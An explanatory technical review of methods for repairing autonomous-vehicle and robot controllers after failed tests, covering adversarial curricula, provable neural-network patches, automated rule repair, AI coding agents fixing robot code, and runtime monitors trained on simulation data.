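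A strong attacker can also create scenes that no driver could survive. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that such scenes teach a driver little except to be timid. They trained their attacker to prefer scenes that a rule-based expert could handle when given the other vehicles' future movements. This cut the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20. They trained a second network to predict where the current driver would fail, and used its predictions to choose the next training scenes.

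| Training method | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks, random choice | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The benefit of removing unsolvable scenes is uncertain. About 96% of the attacks were already solvable, and the improvement from 16.0% to 14.8% is within the variation between repeated runs. In recorded traffic, choosing scenes that matched the driver's current weaknesses brought a larger gain. This supports continuing to search as the driver changes, since a scene that was difficult early in training may be easy later.

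Mei and colleagues also limit the training library to five attacks, or altered versions, per recorded scene, deleting the oldest when a sixth is added. The limit saves computation but brings back some of the risk of cycling, because a driver could relearn a mistake after the attack that exposed it is deleted. The recorded scenes stay in the library, which should at least protect performance in ordinary driving.

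All these drivers are research policies, and even the best crashed in more than a tenth of recorded scenes. So the gains may not carry over to a stronger driver, such as the commercial truck planner that Warner and colleagues tested.

The proportion of adversarial scenes in the training data also matters. *RiskStage* (2026) trains three driving models, each on several different proportions. Training only on adversarial scenes gave the fewest predicted collisions in adversarial tests where the model's choices did not affect what happened next. In closed-loop driving, all three models did best when adversarial scenes made up only 25% or 50% of the training data. *RCG* (2025) criticises CAT and a similar method for favouring near-collisions so strongly that the other vehicles behave unrealistically. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a training constraint so that learning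 to resist attacks does not worsen normal driving. *PCASim* (2026) reports that adversarial training lowered collision rates by about 30% on average, but only compared with an untrained driver.

Attacks are harder to produce for camera-based driving models, because every new scene needs realistic images. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) rebuilt recorded streets as editable 3D scenes, put another vehicle on a collision course and calculated a safe response. It then retrained two driving models once, on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. In a separate closed-loop test, one model's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while the other model improved only modestly.

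The more successful model performed best after the second of five passes through the data, then got worse. Theocharous and colleagues chose the second-pass version for its closed-loop results, so the 28.2% they report may be slightly optimistic. The later decline could mean that the model had learned what it could from a fixed set of failures and needed new ones, or it could be ordinary overfitting to 100 scenarios. Only another round of search on the retrained model would help to distinguish these explanations.

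## Can a repair leave the rest of the behaviour unchanged?

Alternating search and repair would take fewer rounds if each repair changed only what the controller got wrong, but retraining doesn't guarantee this. Replay limits forgetting on average, but the controller can still become unsafe from some starting positions that used to be safe. Some methods therefore protect particular situations or confine the change to a small set of inputs, and a few come with proofs.

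### Why small corrections spread or come too late

Suppose a tiny network steers a vehicle that is x metres to the right of a line, where x is between 0 and 2. Its command is

−max(0, x) + max(0, wx − 1), with the weight w set to 1.

A negative command turns the vehicle left. The first term steers it back towards the line, and the second keeps the command at −1 beyond 1 m. Terms of the form max(0, ·) are called ReLUs, a standard building block of neural networks.

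Engineers find that the turn at 1.5 m is too sharp and want a command of −0.25 there. Setting w to 1.5 achieves this. But the second term now starts to act at 0.67 m instead of 1 m, which unintentionally weakens the command at 0.8 m from −0.8 to −0.6. The example is adapted from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), which traces the problem to the fact that each weight sets both how steeply the output rises and where the slope changes. In a larger network, one weight can affect the output for a great many inputs.

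A correction can also come too late. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 3 m/s, and once a second its controller either keeps the speed or reduces it by 1 m/s for the next second. The original controller always keeps the speed, so a car that starts 9 m from the obstacle is 6 m away after one second, 3 m away after two, and hits it after three.

| Distance and speed | If it keeps its speed | If it brakes |
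|---|---|---|
| 6 m, 3 m/s | 3 m, 3 m/s | 4 m, 2 m/s |
| 3 m, 3 m/s | crash | 1 m, 2 m/s |
| 1 m, 2 m/s | crash | crash |

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that looking only one step ahead is not enough for a repair, unless somebody supplies a list of the states from which failure is already unavoidable. In their example, blocking the last unsafe action forces a car to brake at 3 m, and it crashes one second later. Braking at 6 m would have stopped it with 3 m to spare.

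### Protecting the starts that already succeed

In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) accept that there may be no single network that succeeds from every starting state. They try to repair as many failing starts as possible without losing any that are known to work. Their method uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result, but less and less often as it goes on.

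1. Divide the starting states into small regions and run a verifier on each one. If it proves that every start in a region succeeds, protect that region.
2. Simulate 100 random starts from each region. Put every region with a failure on the repair list, beginning with those that have the highest average robustness value.
3. Take the first region on the list and change the network's weights by small random amounts. Score the new network by the average robustness value of the failing starts plus the average logarithm of the robustness values of the protected starts.
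4. Apply the annealing rule to the score, but reject the new network whatever its score if any sampled start in a protected region now fails.
5. After 100 attempts, protect every region on the list that no longer contains a failure, and go on to the next. Stop when further rounds repair almost nothing.
6. Run the verifier on all the regions again.

The logarithm discourages the search from using up the safety margin of protected starts. It falls as much when a robustness value drops from 1 to 0.1 as when it drops from 0.1 to 0.01, so the same loss of robustness carries a larger penalty closer to failure. The check in step 4 is still necessary because a large gain elsewhere could outweigh that penalty.

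Lu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. An underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds, starting from one of 2,000 regions of distance and heading. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, an underpowered car had to climb out of a valley within 110 seconds, and the test used 900 regions. They also ran the search without protecting anything.

| | Underwater, protected | Underwater, unprotected | Mountain Car, protected | Mountain Car, unprotected |
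|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing regions before repair | 896 | 896 | 523 | 523 |
| Of these, repaired | 730 (81.4%) | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Verified regions before repair | 141 | 141 | 366 | 366 |
| Of these, lost | 0 | 9 | 0 | 29 |
| Verified regions after repair | 173 | 132 | 469 | 485 |

Protection did not reduce the number of repairs on the underwater vehicle, but it reduced the number by about a third on Mountain Car. Ordinary gradient-based training, under the same rule against breaking protected starts, repaired no regions in either test because every step it tried made at least one protected start fail.

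"Repaired" is a much weaker result here than "verified", since it means only that 100 simulated starts succeeded. The underwater vehicle gained 730 repaired regions but only 32 verified ones. Some unverified regions may still be safe, because the verifier cannot always prove that a safe region is safe.

The method neither repairs nor protects regions that have no known failure and no proof, so a repair can make them fail. Mountain Car had 11 of these regions. The protected repair fixed 123 of its 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but Lu and colleagues report 410, so ten other regions must have begun to fail. All ten must have come from those 11, because no verified region was lost. The underwater vehicle had 963 unproven regions and none of them began to fail, but the method did not guarantee this.

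Verification takes most of the computing time. Each verification of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions takes about 130 processor-hours, and the method requires two, while the seven rounds of repair took less than half an hour. The team continued this work in a journal article, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (2025). Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry address a narrower problem, in which the repair must correct one known counterexample without making a separate set of states unsafe. Their solution is efficient but works only for controllers with one special network structure.

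### Patching a network at chosen inputs

Repairing a network without changing the rest of its behaviour is easier if engineers already know which inputs produce wrong outputs and what those outputs should be. They can then treat the network as a fixed function and ignore the vehicle.

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest change to one layer's weights that corrects the network's outputs on a list of inputs. If they change only the last layer and measure the size of the change by the largest change to any single weight, the task becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

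A small change in the weights can still greatly alter the network's behaviour. One of their test networks read handwritten digits and had also been trained to give deliberately odd answers to 100 secret images, as a watermark. Changing its answer to one of these images lowered its accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to an average of 87%. Changing five lowered it to 59%, and changing all 100 lowered it to 5%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also tried to repair a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, alternating repair with verification. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still checking the third repair.

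Sotoudeh and Thakur separate two effects of a network's weights by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy determines where the slope of the output changes, the second determines the output itself, and the repair alters only the second. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the second copy, so a linear programme can repair layers other than the last. On the same collision-avoidance network, the repair took 21 seconds and introduced no errors at 5,466 test points that had been correct, whereas fine-tuning introduced errors at 650 of them. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 faulty points that it had not been required to fix.

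REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network. The inputs of a ReLU network fall into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. REASSURE finds the region that contains the faulty input and calculates the smallest correction that works throughout that region. The patch applies this correction inside the region and fades it to zero in a thin strip around the edge.

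The steering network shows how the three kinds of repair differ. All of them produce the command that the engineers wanted at 1.5 m.

| Command at | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.5 m | 1.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Changed weight | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Two copies | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Local patch | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With two copies, the command at 0.8 m stays the same, but the command now jumps from −1 to −0.5 as the vehicle crosses the 1 m mark. Fu and Li criticise the method for such jumps and for still failing to confine a change to one region in larger networks. They prove that their own patch does not change any region that doesn't touch the repaired one. If the strip is thin enough, neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it.

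Fu and Li compared REASSURE with the two-copy method on a simplified collision-avoidance network that gave wrong advice in 87 regions when another aircraft approached from the left. Both methods corrected all 87. To look for side effects, Fu and Li checked 79 regions where the network correctly handled an approach from the right. REASSURE broke none of them, while the two-copy method broke up to 8% in some of the runs that repaired fewer regions. REASSURE also kept the network's accuracy at about 98%, compared with 83% to 90% for the two-copy method.

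Each patch added an average of 66 parameters to a network of about 3,000, so 87 patches would almost triple its size. Patches may also work poorly within the region they are meant to correct. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) compared REASSURE with its own repair method and found that REASSURE significantly reduced performance there.

For a vehicle, the greater difficulty is knowing what to patch. These methods need a list of inputs and acceptable outputs, but a counterexample from a simulator shows only that a run ended badly. In the braking example, somebody would have to work out that the command at 6 m was wrong, even though the failure came later. A local patch can also change how the vehicle behaves outside the patched region. Any run that passes through the region exits it in a different state than before the patch, and may then reach situations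 that no test has covered.

### Tracing a failure back to an earlier decision

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, combines local patches with sound reachability analysis, which computes sets guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The method is named after engineering change orders, the small corrections that chip designers make to a finished circuit.

The analysis works on controllers that divide the states into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent like a neural network but run as a digital circuit of small look-up tables. Because the command is the same throughout a cell, the analysis doesn't have to estimate the possible outputs of a neural network across a range of inputs.

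The procedure is as follows, with the car from the braking example as an illustration.

1. **Compute forwards.** Starting from boxes that cover all the starting states, calculate the boxes that the system could occupy after each decision. The car goes from 9 m to 6 m to 3 m.
2. **Find the failing boxes.** A box fails if the current command could lead from it to an unsafe state, including between two decisions. The car's first failing box is at 3 m, where keeping its speed causes a crash.
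3. **Look for another command.** Braking at 3 m avoids a crash in the next second, so ReachECO accepts it for now and repeats the forward calculation. This produces a new failing box at 1 m and 2 m/s, from which every command leads to a crash.
4. **Backtrack.** Go back one decision and look for commands that keep the system safe for one step longer than before. At 3 m, the car needs two safe steps and has no way to get them. At 6 m, it needs three, and braking provides them. ReachECO can also record states from which no command helps, so that later searches stop as soon as they reach one.
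5. **Combine the repairs.** Each successful search gives a constraint that lists the commands that would work. Two failures may require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one set of commands that satisfies every constraint and stays close to the original controller. If there is none, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs to an earlier decision and tries again.
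6. **Check again.** Resume the forward calculation from the earliest step that the repair could have affected.
7. **Build the patch.** Add a small circuit that recognises the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the command. In every other cell the correction is zero, so the original command remains exactly the same.

In step 4, a command counts as safe only if every box it might lead to also has a safe command, and so on for the required number of steps. The search therefore resembles a game in which the controller chooses a command and the worst possible outcome follows.

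### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties. The first is soundness, which means that any controller ReachECO returns is safe from all the starting states for the number of steps checked. If the boxes at one step all lie within those of the step before, the system can never leave them, so the controller is safe indefinitely.

The second is that ReachECO always terminates, with either a safe controller or the answer "unknown", whereas search-and-repair loops for ordinary neural networks can run forever. It terminates because a finite number of cells and commands allows only finitely many controllers, and each new constraint rules out the one that just failed. The number of controllers can be enormous, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

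The third guarantee is relative completeness. ReachECO will find a controller that passes the reachability check if one exists with the same cells and commands, provided that it tries every command and the solver has enough time. The researchers call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". In practice ReachECO tries a short list of commands, so the guarantee covers only repairs that use those commands. An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't prove that no safe controller exists.

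### What the experiments found

The main test was cruise control behind another car, with a starting gap of up to 100 m. Before repair, each of the five trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 runs. ReachECO made all five provably safe for an unlimited time. Kresse and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, some of which were given in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

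| Method | Knows the hopeless states | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining a controller of the same kind | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining a ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| REASSURE patches on a ReLU network | Yes | No | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| STLGym on a ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

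The times for REASSURE and STLGym cover only the repair. REASSURE changed the fewest commands, partly because the ReLU network was already safer than most of the other controllers. The available verifier could not process the patched network, so nobody knows whether the repair was complete.

STLGym retrains a controller with a reward based on the robustness value. As in the second ReachECO run, the only requirement was that the cars must not touch. The researchers ran STLGym five times and tested ten versions of the controller from each run. Every version still crashed from some starting states close to those where a crash becomes unavoidable. In some runs, the retrained controller also drove much worse than the original.

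For the 19-second result, ReachECO considered only full braking as a repair, a restriction that required some knowledge of driving. With a choice of 11 commands, searches from 100 m had to look at least 11 decisions ahead and became infeasible. Searches from up to 30 m took 163 seconds, or 29 seconds when ReachECO recorded hopeless states during the search. The simulated brakes were also unrealistic, with a deceleration of up to 100 m/s², about ten times what a road car can achieve.

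In the second test, Car2D, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three decisions. ReachECO changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the new version passed. The simulated runs had rarely entered some of those cells. Those cells may have contained rare failures that the runs missed, or the violation may have been a false alarm. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell which, so the result doesn't show that the repair made the car safer in practice.

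The third test was a spacecraft docking manoeuvre that took more than 850 decisions. ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third controller had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region, and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. For that controller, patching every cell from which a command might break the limit, even those the spacecraft could not reach, would have required at least 19 times as much extra circuitry.

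None of these systems has more than four state variables, and each needed its own hand-derived bounds on how the vehicle moves between decisions. The proofs also assume that the equations of motion are correct. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, a vehicle with a certified controller can still crash.

TaxiNet's state has only three numbers, which is small enough for ReachECO, but its camera is an obstacle. ReachECO requires a single known command from the controller throughout each cell. An aircraft in the same position receives different images in sunshine and under cloud, and the controller may give different commands in response. Engineers could more easily apply ReachECO to the steering rule, which receives two numbers, but they would then need a reliable bound on the network's errors.

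## How is hand-written control software repaired after failed tests?

Much driving and flight software consists of rules, planners and constants that engineers wrote by hand. TaxiNet's steering rule is a very small example. Repairing such software means editing it, and the edit may change only one number. Engineers can usually read and judge the result, which is much harder with a retrained or patched network.

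Programs that repair other programs automatically mostly follow the same procedure:

1. Run a set of tests and compare which statements the failing and passing runs execute, to find the statements most likely to be at fault.
2. Change a suspect statement.
3. Rerun all the tests, including those that passed before.
4. Keep the change if it fixes failures without causing regressions. Otherwise, try another.

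*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists avoidance, lane changes and intersections among the driving functions that bugs affected most. It also notes that researchers have paid little attention to repairing configuration values, such as speed limits and timeouts.

### Conflicts between driving features

A car may have one feature that follows the vehicle ahead and another that obeys traffic signs. If the vehicle ahead speeds past a 50 km/h sign, the first feature commands acceleration and the second commands braking. Integration rules determine which command the car follows. The car checks these rules in order at every time step, so a wrong threshold or rule order can cause a failure even when each feature works properly.

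Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, present ARIEL, a method for repairing these rules. They tried it on two versions of an industrial system with four features and 204 rules. The company's developers had designed the tests by hand to execute every statement in the rules. Four of nine tests failed on one version and two of seven on the other. Engineers can also find such conflicts by automated search. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* describes a method that found more than twice as many as two standard ways of guiding a search.

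Tarantula, a common formula for locating faults, scores each statement as F/(P + F), where F is the share of failing tests that execute the statement and P is the share of passing tests that do. It works poorly for driving because each test runs the rules 1,200 times. If every test executes every rule at least once, every rule scores 0.5.

ARIEL therefore replaces the numerator, F, with one that counts each failure only against the rule in force when it happened and gives severe failures more weight. Suppose one test ends with the car hitting a pedestrian under rule A (severity 0.6), and another ends with mild speeding under rule B (severity 0.2). If every test executes both rules, A scores (0.6/0.8)/2 = 0.375, B scores 0.125 and all other rules score 0. ARIEL picks statements at random in proportion to their scores, so it is three times as likely to edit A as B.

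ARIEL can change a threshold, reverse a comparison, swap an arithmetic operator or move a rule up or down the order, but it never adds a rule. It makes one or more random edits, runs all the tests and compares the worst remaining violation of each safety requirement. If one edited version fixes the pedestrian failure and another fixes the speeding, ARIEL keeps both in an archive and builds on them until a single version passes all the tests.

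Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran ARIEL and three simpler methods 20 times on each version, with a limit of 16 hours per run.

| Method | Runs that fixed all 4 failing tests | Runs that fixed both failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| ARIEL | 20 | 20 |
| Random, several edits at a time | 12 | 5 |
| Random, one edit at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Genetic programming | 0 | 0 |

On a laptop, ARIEL took an average of 5 hours on the first version and 11 on the second. One pass through the tests takes 20 or 30 minutes, so ARIEL could test only about 15 to 22 candidates in that time. Genetic programming did badly because it evaluates a whole pool of candidates in each round and never got beyond two rounds.

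For the speeding car, ARIEL moved the traffic-sign rule above the car-following rule and made it take effect at a greater distance. The company's engineers had mostly suggested adding a new rule for each failure. After seeing ARIEL's patches, they agreed that editing existing rules was better where possible, because a long list of rules is hard to maintain and new rules can introduce faults.

### Passing the tests without fixing the fault

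ARIEL's final patches caused no regressions in the 9 and 7 tests, but Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did not try them on other tests. A patch can pass a few tests and still be wrong, which researchers call overfitting. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) describes the same risk with language models, whose patches may pass the immediate tests without fixing the underlying problem, or may add new bugs.

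Suppose a car must slow to 50 km/h before it reaches a sign, and its rule for signs takes effect 20 m before that point. The car brakes at 3 m/s² and needs more distance to slow down when it is going faster. The developers test it at 60 and 70 km/h.

| Speed | Distance needed | Original rule, 20 m | Patch 1, 35 m | Patch 2, distance calculated from speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (tested) | 14 m | passes | passes | passes |
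| 70 km/h (tested) | 31 m | fails | passes | passes |
| 80 km/h (not tested) | 50 m | fails | fails | passes |

Both patches pass both tests, but only the second corrects the mistake of using a fixed distance. A repair program that can only change thresholds cannot produce the second patch. If a test at 80 km/h were added, the program would raise the threshold, perhaps to 55 m. That would still be too short at 90 km/h, and it would make a car at 60 km/h brake much earlier than necessary.

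### Patching drones from written policies

One way to reduce overfitting is to repair the software against a general statement of what it should do. *PGPATCH* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2022) did this for ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, three widely used programs for controlling drones and other robotic vehicles. Of 1,257 past bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, 98.2% were logic bugs, which make the vehicle behave wrongly without crashing the program.

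A policy for ArduPilot requires a drone with a low battery to fly home if it is more than 2 m away and otherwise to land where it is. The code compared the distance with an adjustable setting instead of 2 m. If somebody changed this setting to 1 m and the return altitude to 300 m, a drone just under 2 m from home could climb 300 m on a low battery instead of landing.

PGPatch takes the policy as an "if … then …" formula, along with one set of inputs that triggers the bug. It matches the terms in the formula to variables in the code, reproduces the failure in a simulator and chooses one of five kinds of edit:

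- add a missing condition
- correct an existing condition
- run an existing check throughout the flight instead of only before take-off
- disable a statement
- keep a setting within its permitted range

For the battery bug, PGPatch changed the condition to "distance greater than 2". The bug remained because the code measured distance in centimetres. PGPatch is designed to try other units when a patch fails, and dividing the distance by 100 fixed the bug. It corrected 20 of 59 initially faulty patches this way.

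Many of the bugs and formulas came from PGFuzz, a tool by Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) that searches for commands, settings and conditions that make a vehicle violate a policy. In the main experiment, PGPatch fixed 258 of 297 bugs (86.9%). This rate overstates how well PGPatch fixes bugs in general, because the researchers had selected bugs that suited its five kinds of edit. In a random sample of 210 bugs from the three programs' histories, only 94 met the selection criteria, and PGPatch fixed 77 of those. Some of the other 116 might have been fixable, because the criteria also excluded old bugs and ones that a simulator could not reproduce. Even so, the researchers estimated that the five kinds of edit could fix only about a third of the 1,257 past bugs. Most of the rest needed new features, new functions or other complex changes.

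Creating a patch took an average of 12.5 minutes, and checking it took 2.8 hours. The check runs ArduPilot's standard flight tests, adapted for the other two programs, and uses PGFuzz to look for new ways to trigger the bug or violate other policies. It also compares the vehicle's motion before and after the patch. The researchers saw no significant loss of performance with all the patches installed together. Their check for regressions is much broader than ARIEL's, but a patch can alter a vehicle's physical behaviour in ways that are hard to test for. In a later paper, *PatchVerif*, Kim, Ozmen and colleagues say this is why existing automated methods struggle to identify faulty patches.

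The repair also depends on the formula. If a developer writes a wrong policy that contradicts no other policy, PGPatch may build the mistake into the software. Still, writing a policy seems easier than writing a patch. Eighteen experienced users and developers each tried to do both for five bugs. On average, they wrote 4.6 correct formulas and 2 correct patches, and took 2.6 minutes per formula and 31.7 minutes per patch.

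### Rules that a language model adds to the planner

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write new rules for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It started from eight simulated scenarios, taken from earlier work, in which Apollo usually crashed, got stuck or broke a traffic law.

FixDrive first calculates the robustness value throughout the recorded drive. It marks the moment of violation, when the value reaches zero, and an earlier near miss, when the value first falls to a chosen threshold. If the speed limit is 60 km/h and the threshold is 5, a car that gradually speeds up has its near miss at 55 km/h and its violation at 60.

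FixDrive then gives OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo pictures of the two moments, the rule the car broke, the weather and the planner's current settings. The model has to answer in µDrive, a small language for driving rules. For example, one µDrive rule sets the planned speed to 30 km/h when the car enters a junction on a green light with an obstacle within 20 m, and keeps it there until the car leaves the junction.

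A rule like this is a repair, because engineers add it to the software between drives. It is also a runtime restriction, because it limits the planner only when the rule's conditions are met during a drive. The planner still controls the car, whereas a runtime guard might hand control to a fallback. If the car fails to detect the obstacle, the rule's conditions are never met and the rule can't help.

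Sun and colleagues generated 20 proposals per scenario and tested each in the scenario it was meant to fix. They also tried REDriver, which adjusts the planned path during the drive.

| Problem | Runs passed, original Apollo | Runs passed, REDriver | FixDrive proposals that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision after failing to yield at a green light | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Collision when turning left at a stop sign | 0% | 0% | 50% |
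| Entering a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entering a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stopping behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Driving too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approaching a junction with a traffic jam | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Getting stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

At least one proposal worked in every scenario, and the working proposals then passed every run. REDriver failed in the first scenario because Apollo had decided not to yield, based on a wrong prediction about the other car, and REDriver could not reverse that decision. FixDrive's rule made Apollo keep larger distances before the conflict arose.

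The analysis took less than 15 minutes per violation, and each proposal cost about 8 cents. For the stationary vehicle, 15% of proposals worked, so engineers would need about seven attempts on average. Those would cost roughly 50 cents in total, not counting the simulations to test them. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, so current models may need fewer attempts.

To check for regressions, Sun and colleagues applied the 22 rule programs that FixDrive had generated to Apollo's 269 official scenarios. The car completed 253 of them, including all 244 it had completed before. Accidents fell from nine to eight, and the researchers attribute all eight to other road users. On one of the three maps, however, the car drove faster and used an estimated 33% more energy.

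This is good evidence that the rules did little harm in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that they would fix variations of the eight original problems. The near-miss threshold may also be overfitted. Sun and colleagues tried seven values and used 15, the only one that led to a working repair in all eight scenarios. They had no separate scenarios for checking that choice.

### AI coding agents

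AI coding agents can read a whole program and change any part of it, so they don't need a fixed list of edits. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) tested several agents on the navigation software of a simulated two-wheeled robot. Dan inserted one or two faults into correct code, then gave the agent the code, a description of the symptoms and a simulator. A repair counted as successful if the robot then passed every hidden check, including 21 missions the agent had never seen.

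In one task, the robot's control software had two faults. The first cut the robot's steering strength to a tenth of normal, which made it miss points on its route. The second removed a line that slowed the robot while it turned. The steering fault alone caused 6 failed missions, and both faults together caused 16. The missing line alone caused none, because a robot with normal steering turns quickly anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 restored the steering and passed every check, but did not restore the missing line.

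This happened often. The table covers all 100 generated tasks, the 50 two-fault tasks that Dan analysed in detail, and a separate set of 97 real bugs.

| Model | Repairs passed, 100 tasks | Repairs passed, 50 two-fault tasks | Of these, both faults removed | Repairs passed, 97 real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 49 | 17 | 88 |
| GPT 6.1 | 97 | 49 | 25 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 48 | 26 | 85 |
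| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71 | 27 | 9 | 74 |

The task partly explains the low numbers for removing both faults. Of the 32 faults that Opus left behind, 18 were configuration constants whose correct values were not in the documentation. Where the documentation did describe the correct form of every hidden fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 successful repairs. The instructions also asked for minimal fixes, which may have discouraged Opus from changing code that seemed harmless.

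The faults left behind still matter for safety. Speed caps, timeouts and emergency stops often take effect only when something else goes wrong, so ordinary tests may not reveal that one is missing. To find the missing line in the example, engineers would have to add another fault to the repaired robot and test it.

Agents were much worse at diagnosing faults without the code. They could take a limited number of measurements of the robot and then had to choose from a list of possible causes. Opus identified both faults in only 10 of the 50 two-fault tasks, probably in part because the instructions didn't mention that there might be two. When it could use a simulator to see what each possible cause would produce, it was right every time.

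The 97 real bugs came from ArduPilot and two packages of the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software. The three stronger models fixed 88% to 91% of them, but the original fixes are public and the models may have seen some in training. For these bugs, a repair counted as successful if it passed the tests that the developers had added with their own fix. Dan could not count the faults that remained after a repair, because only the reported bug was known.

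## How do found failures become a runtime monitor?

Repairs usually leave some failures behind. The best retrained version of TaxiNet still failed in 14% of runs, and the coding agents often removed only one of two faults. A runtime monitor is meant to catch the remaining failures during operation, and engineers can train one on the simulation records from their search.

A monitor can use only what the aircraft can measure, not everything a simulator records, such as the aircraft's exact position. It also has to raise its alarm early enough for a fallback to help.

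### From simulation records to training examples

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe a procedure that uses the VERIFAI toolkit, with TaxiNet as their example.

1. **Choose the signals.** Keep only what the system can measure reliably in operation, such as the weather and the time of day. The camera image and the network's estimates are also available, but Torfah and colleagues advise against using them, because they are what the monitor has to check. Engineers can calculate further signals from the reliable ones, such as the recent change in heading.
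2. **Cut each run into windows.** Each window covers a fixed number of time steps and can start anywhere in the run. A monitor trained on whole runs might come to depend on how the simulations began, or on events too old to matter.
3. **Label each window by what happens next.** The label says whether the system fails within a set time after the window, called the prediction horizon. Engineers base the horizon on how long the fallback needs to make the system safe.
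4. **Resolve contradictions.** Two windows can contain identical signals and have different labels, because the signals leave out something that mattered. The cautious solution is to label both as failures. Another is to average their robustness values.
5. **Train a classifier** on the labeled windows.

In an invented example, the only signal is whether the aircraft is on skid marks, and a failure means straying more than 2.5 m from the centreline. Each window is three steps long, and the horizon is two steps.

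| Steps in window | On skid marks? | Largest error in the next two steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | no, yes, no | 0.5 m | safe |
| 2–4 | yes, no, no | 1.0 m | safe |
| 3–5 | no, no, yes | 1.8 m | safe |
| 4–6 | no, yes, yes | 2.4 m | safe |
| 5–7 | yes, yes, yes | 2.9 m | failure |

A classifier could learn from this run to raise the alarm after three consecutive steps on skid marks. With a horizon of three steps, the preceding window would also count as a failure, because the error reaches 2.9 m at step 9. The alarm would then come one step earlier, but it would also go off on shorter patches from which the aircraft might have recovered.

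Torfah and colleagues used a decision tree as the monitor. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as "is it after noon?", and may get some examples wrong. They weighted the errors so that training would accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed failures. Engineers can also read the tree and check whether its questions make sense. Torfah and colleagues considered methods that find the simplest monitor consistent with every label, but these work badly with noisy simulations and many signals. Even a coarse description of TaxiNet's surroundings, with 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks, has 6,144 combinations.

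### Two monitors for TaxiNet

The training data came from 500 simulated runs. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. To avoid alarms over brief violations, Torfah and colleagues skipped the five steps after each window and labeled the window safe if the requirement held in at least eight of the next ten steps.

The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 18:00 under a clear sky, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. Fremont and colleagues had found that the aircraft's shadow misled the network on clear afternoons. The monitor had no input for shadows, but the time and cloud cover together were a good substitute.

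With this monitor running, the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers in many simulations. A long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline there. None of the monitor's signals changed during a run, so it could not distinguish this stretch from the rest of the runway.

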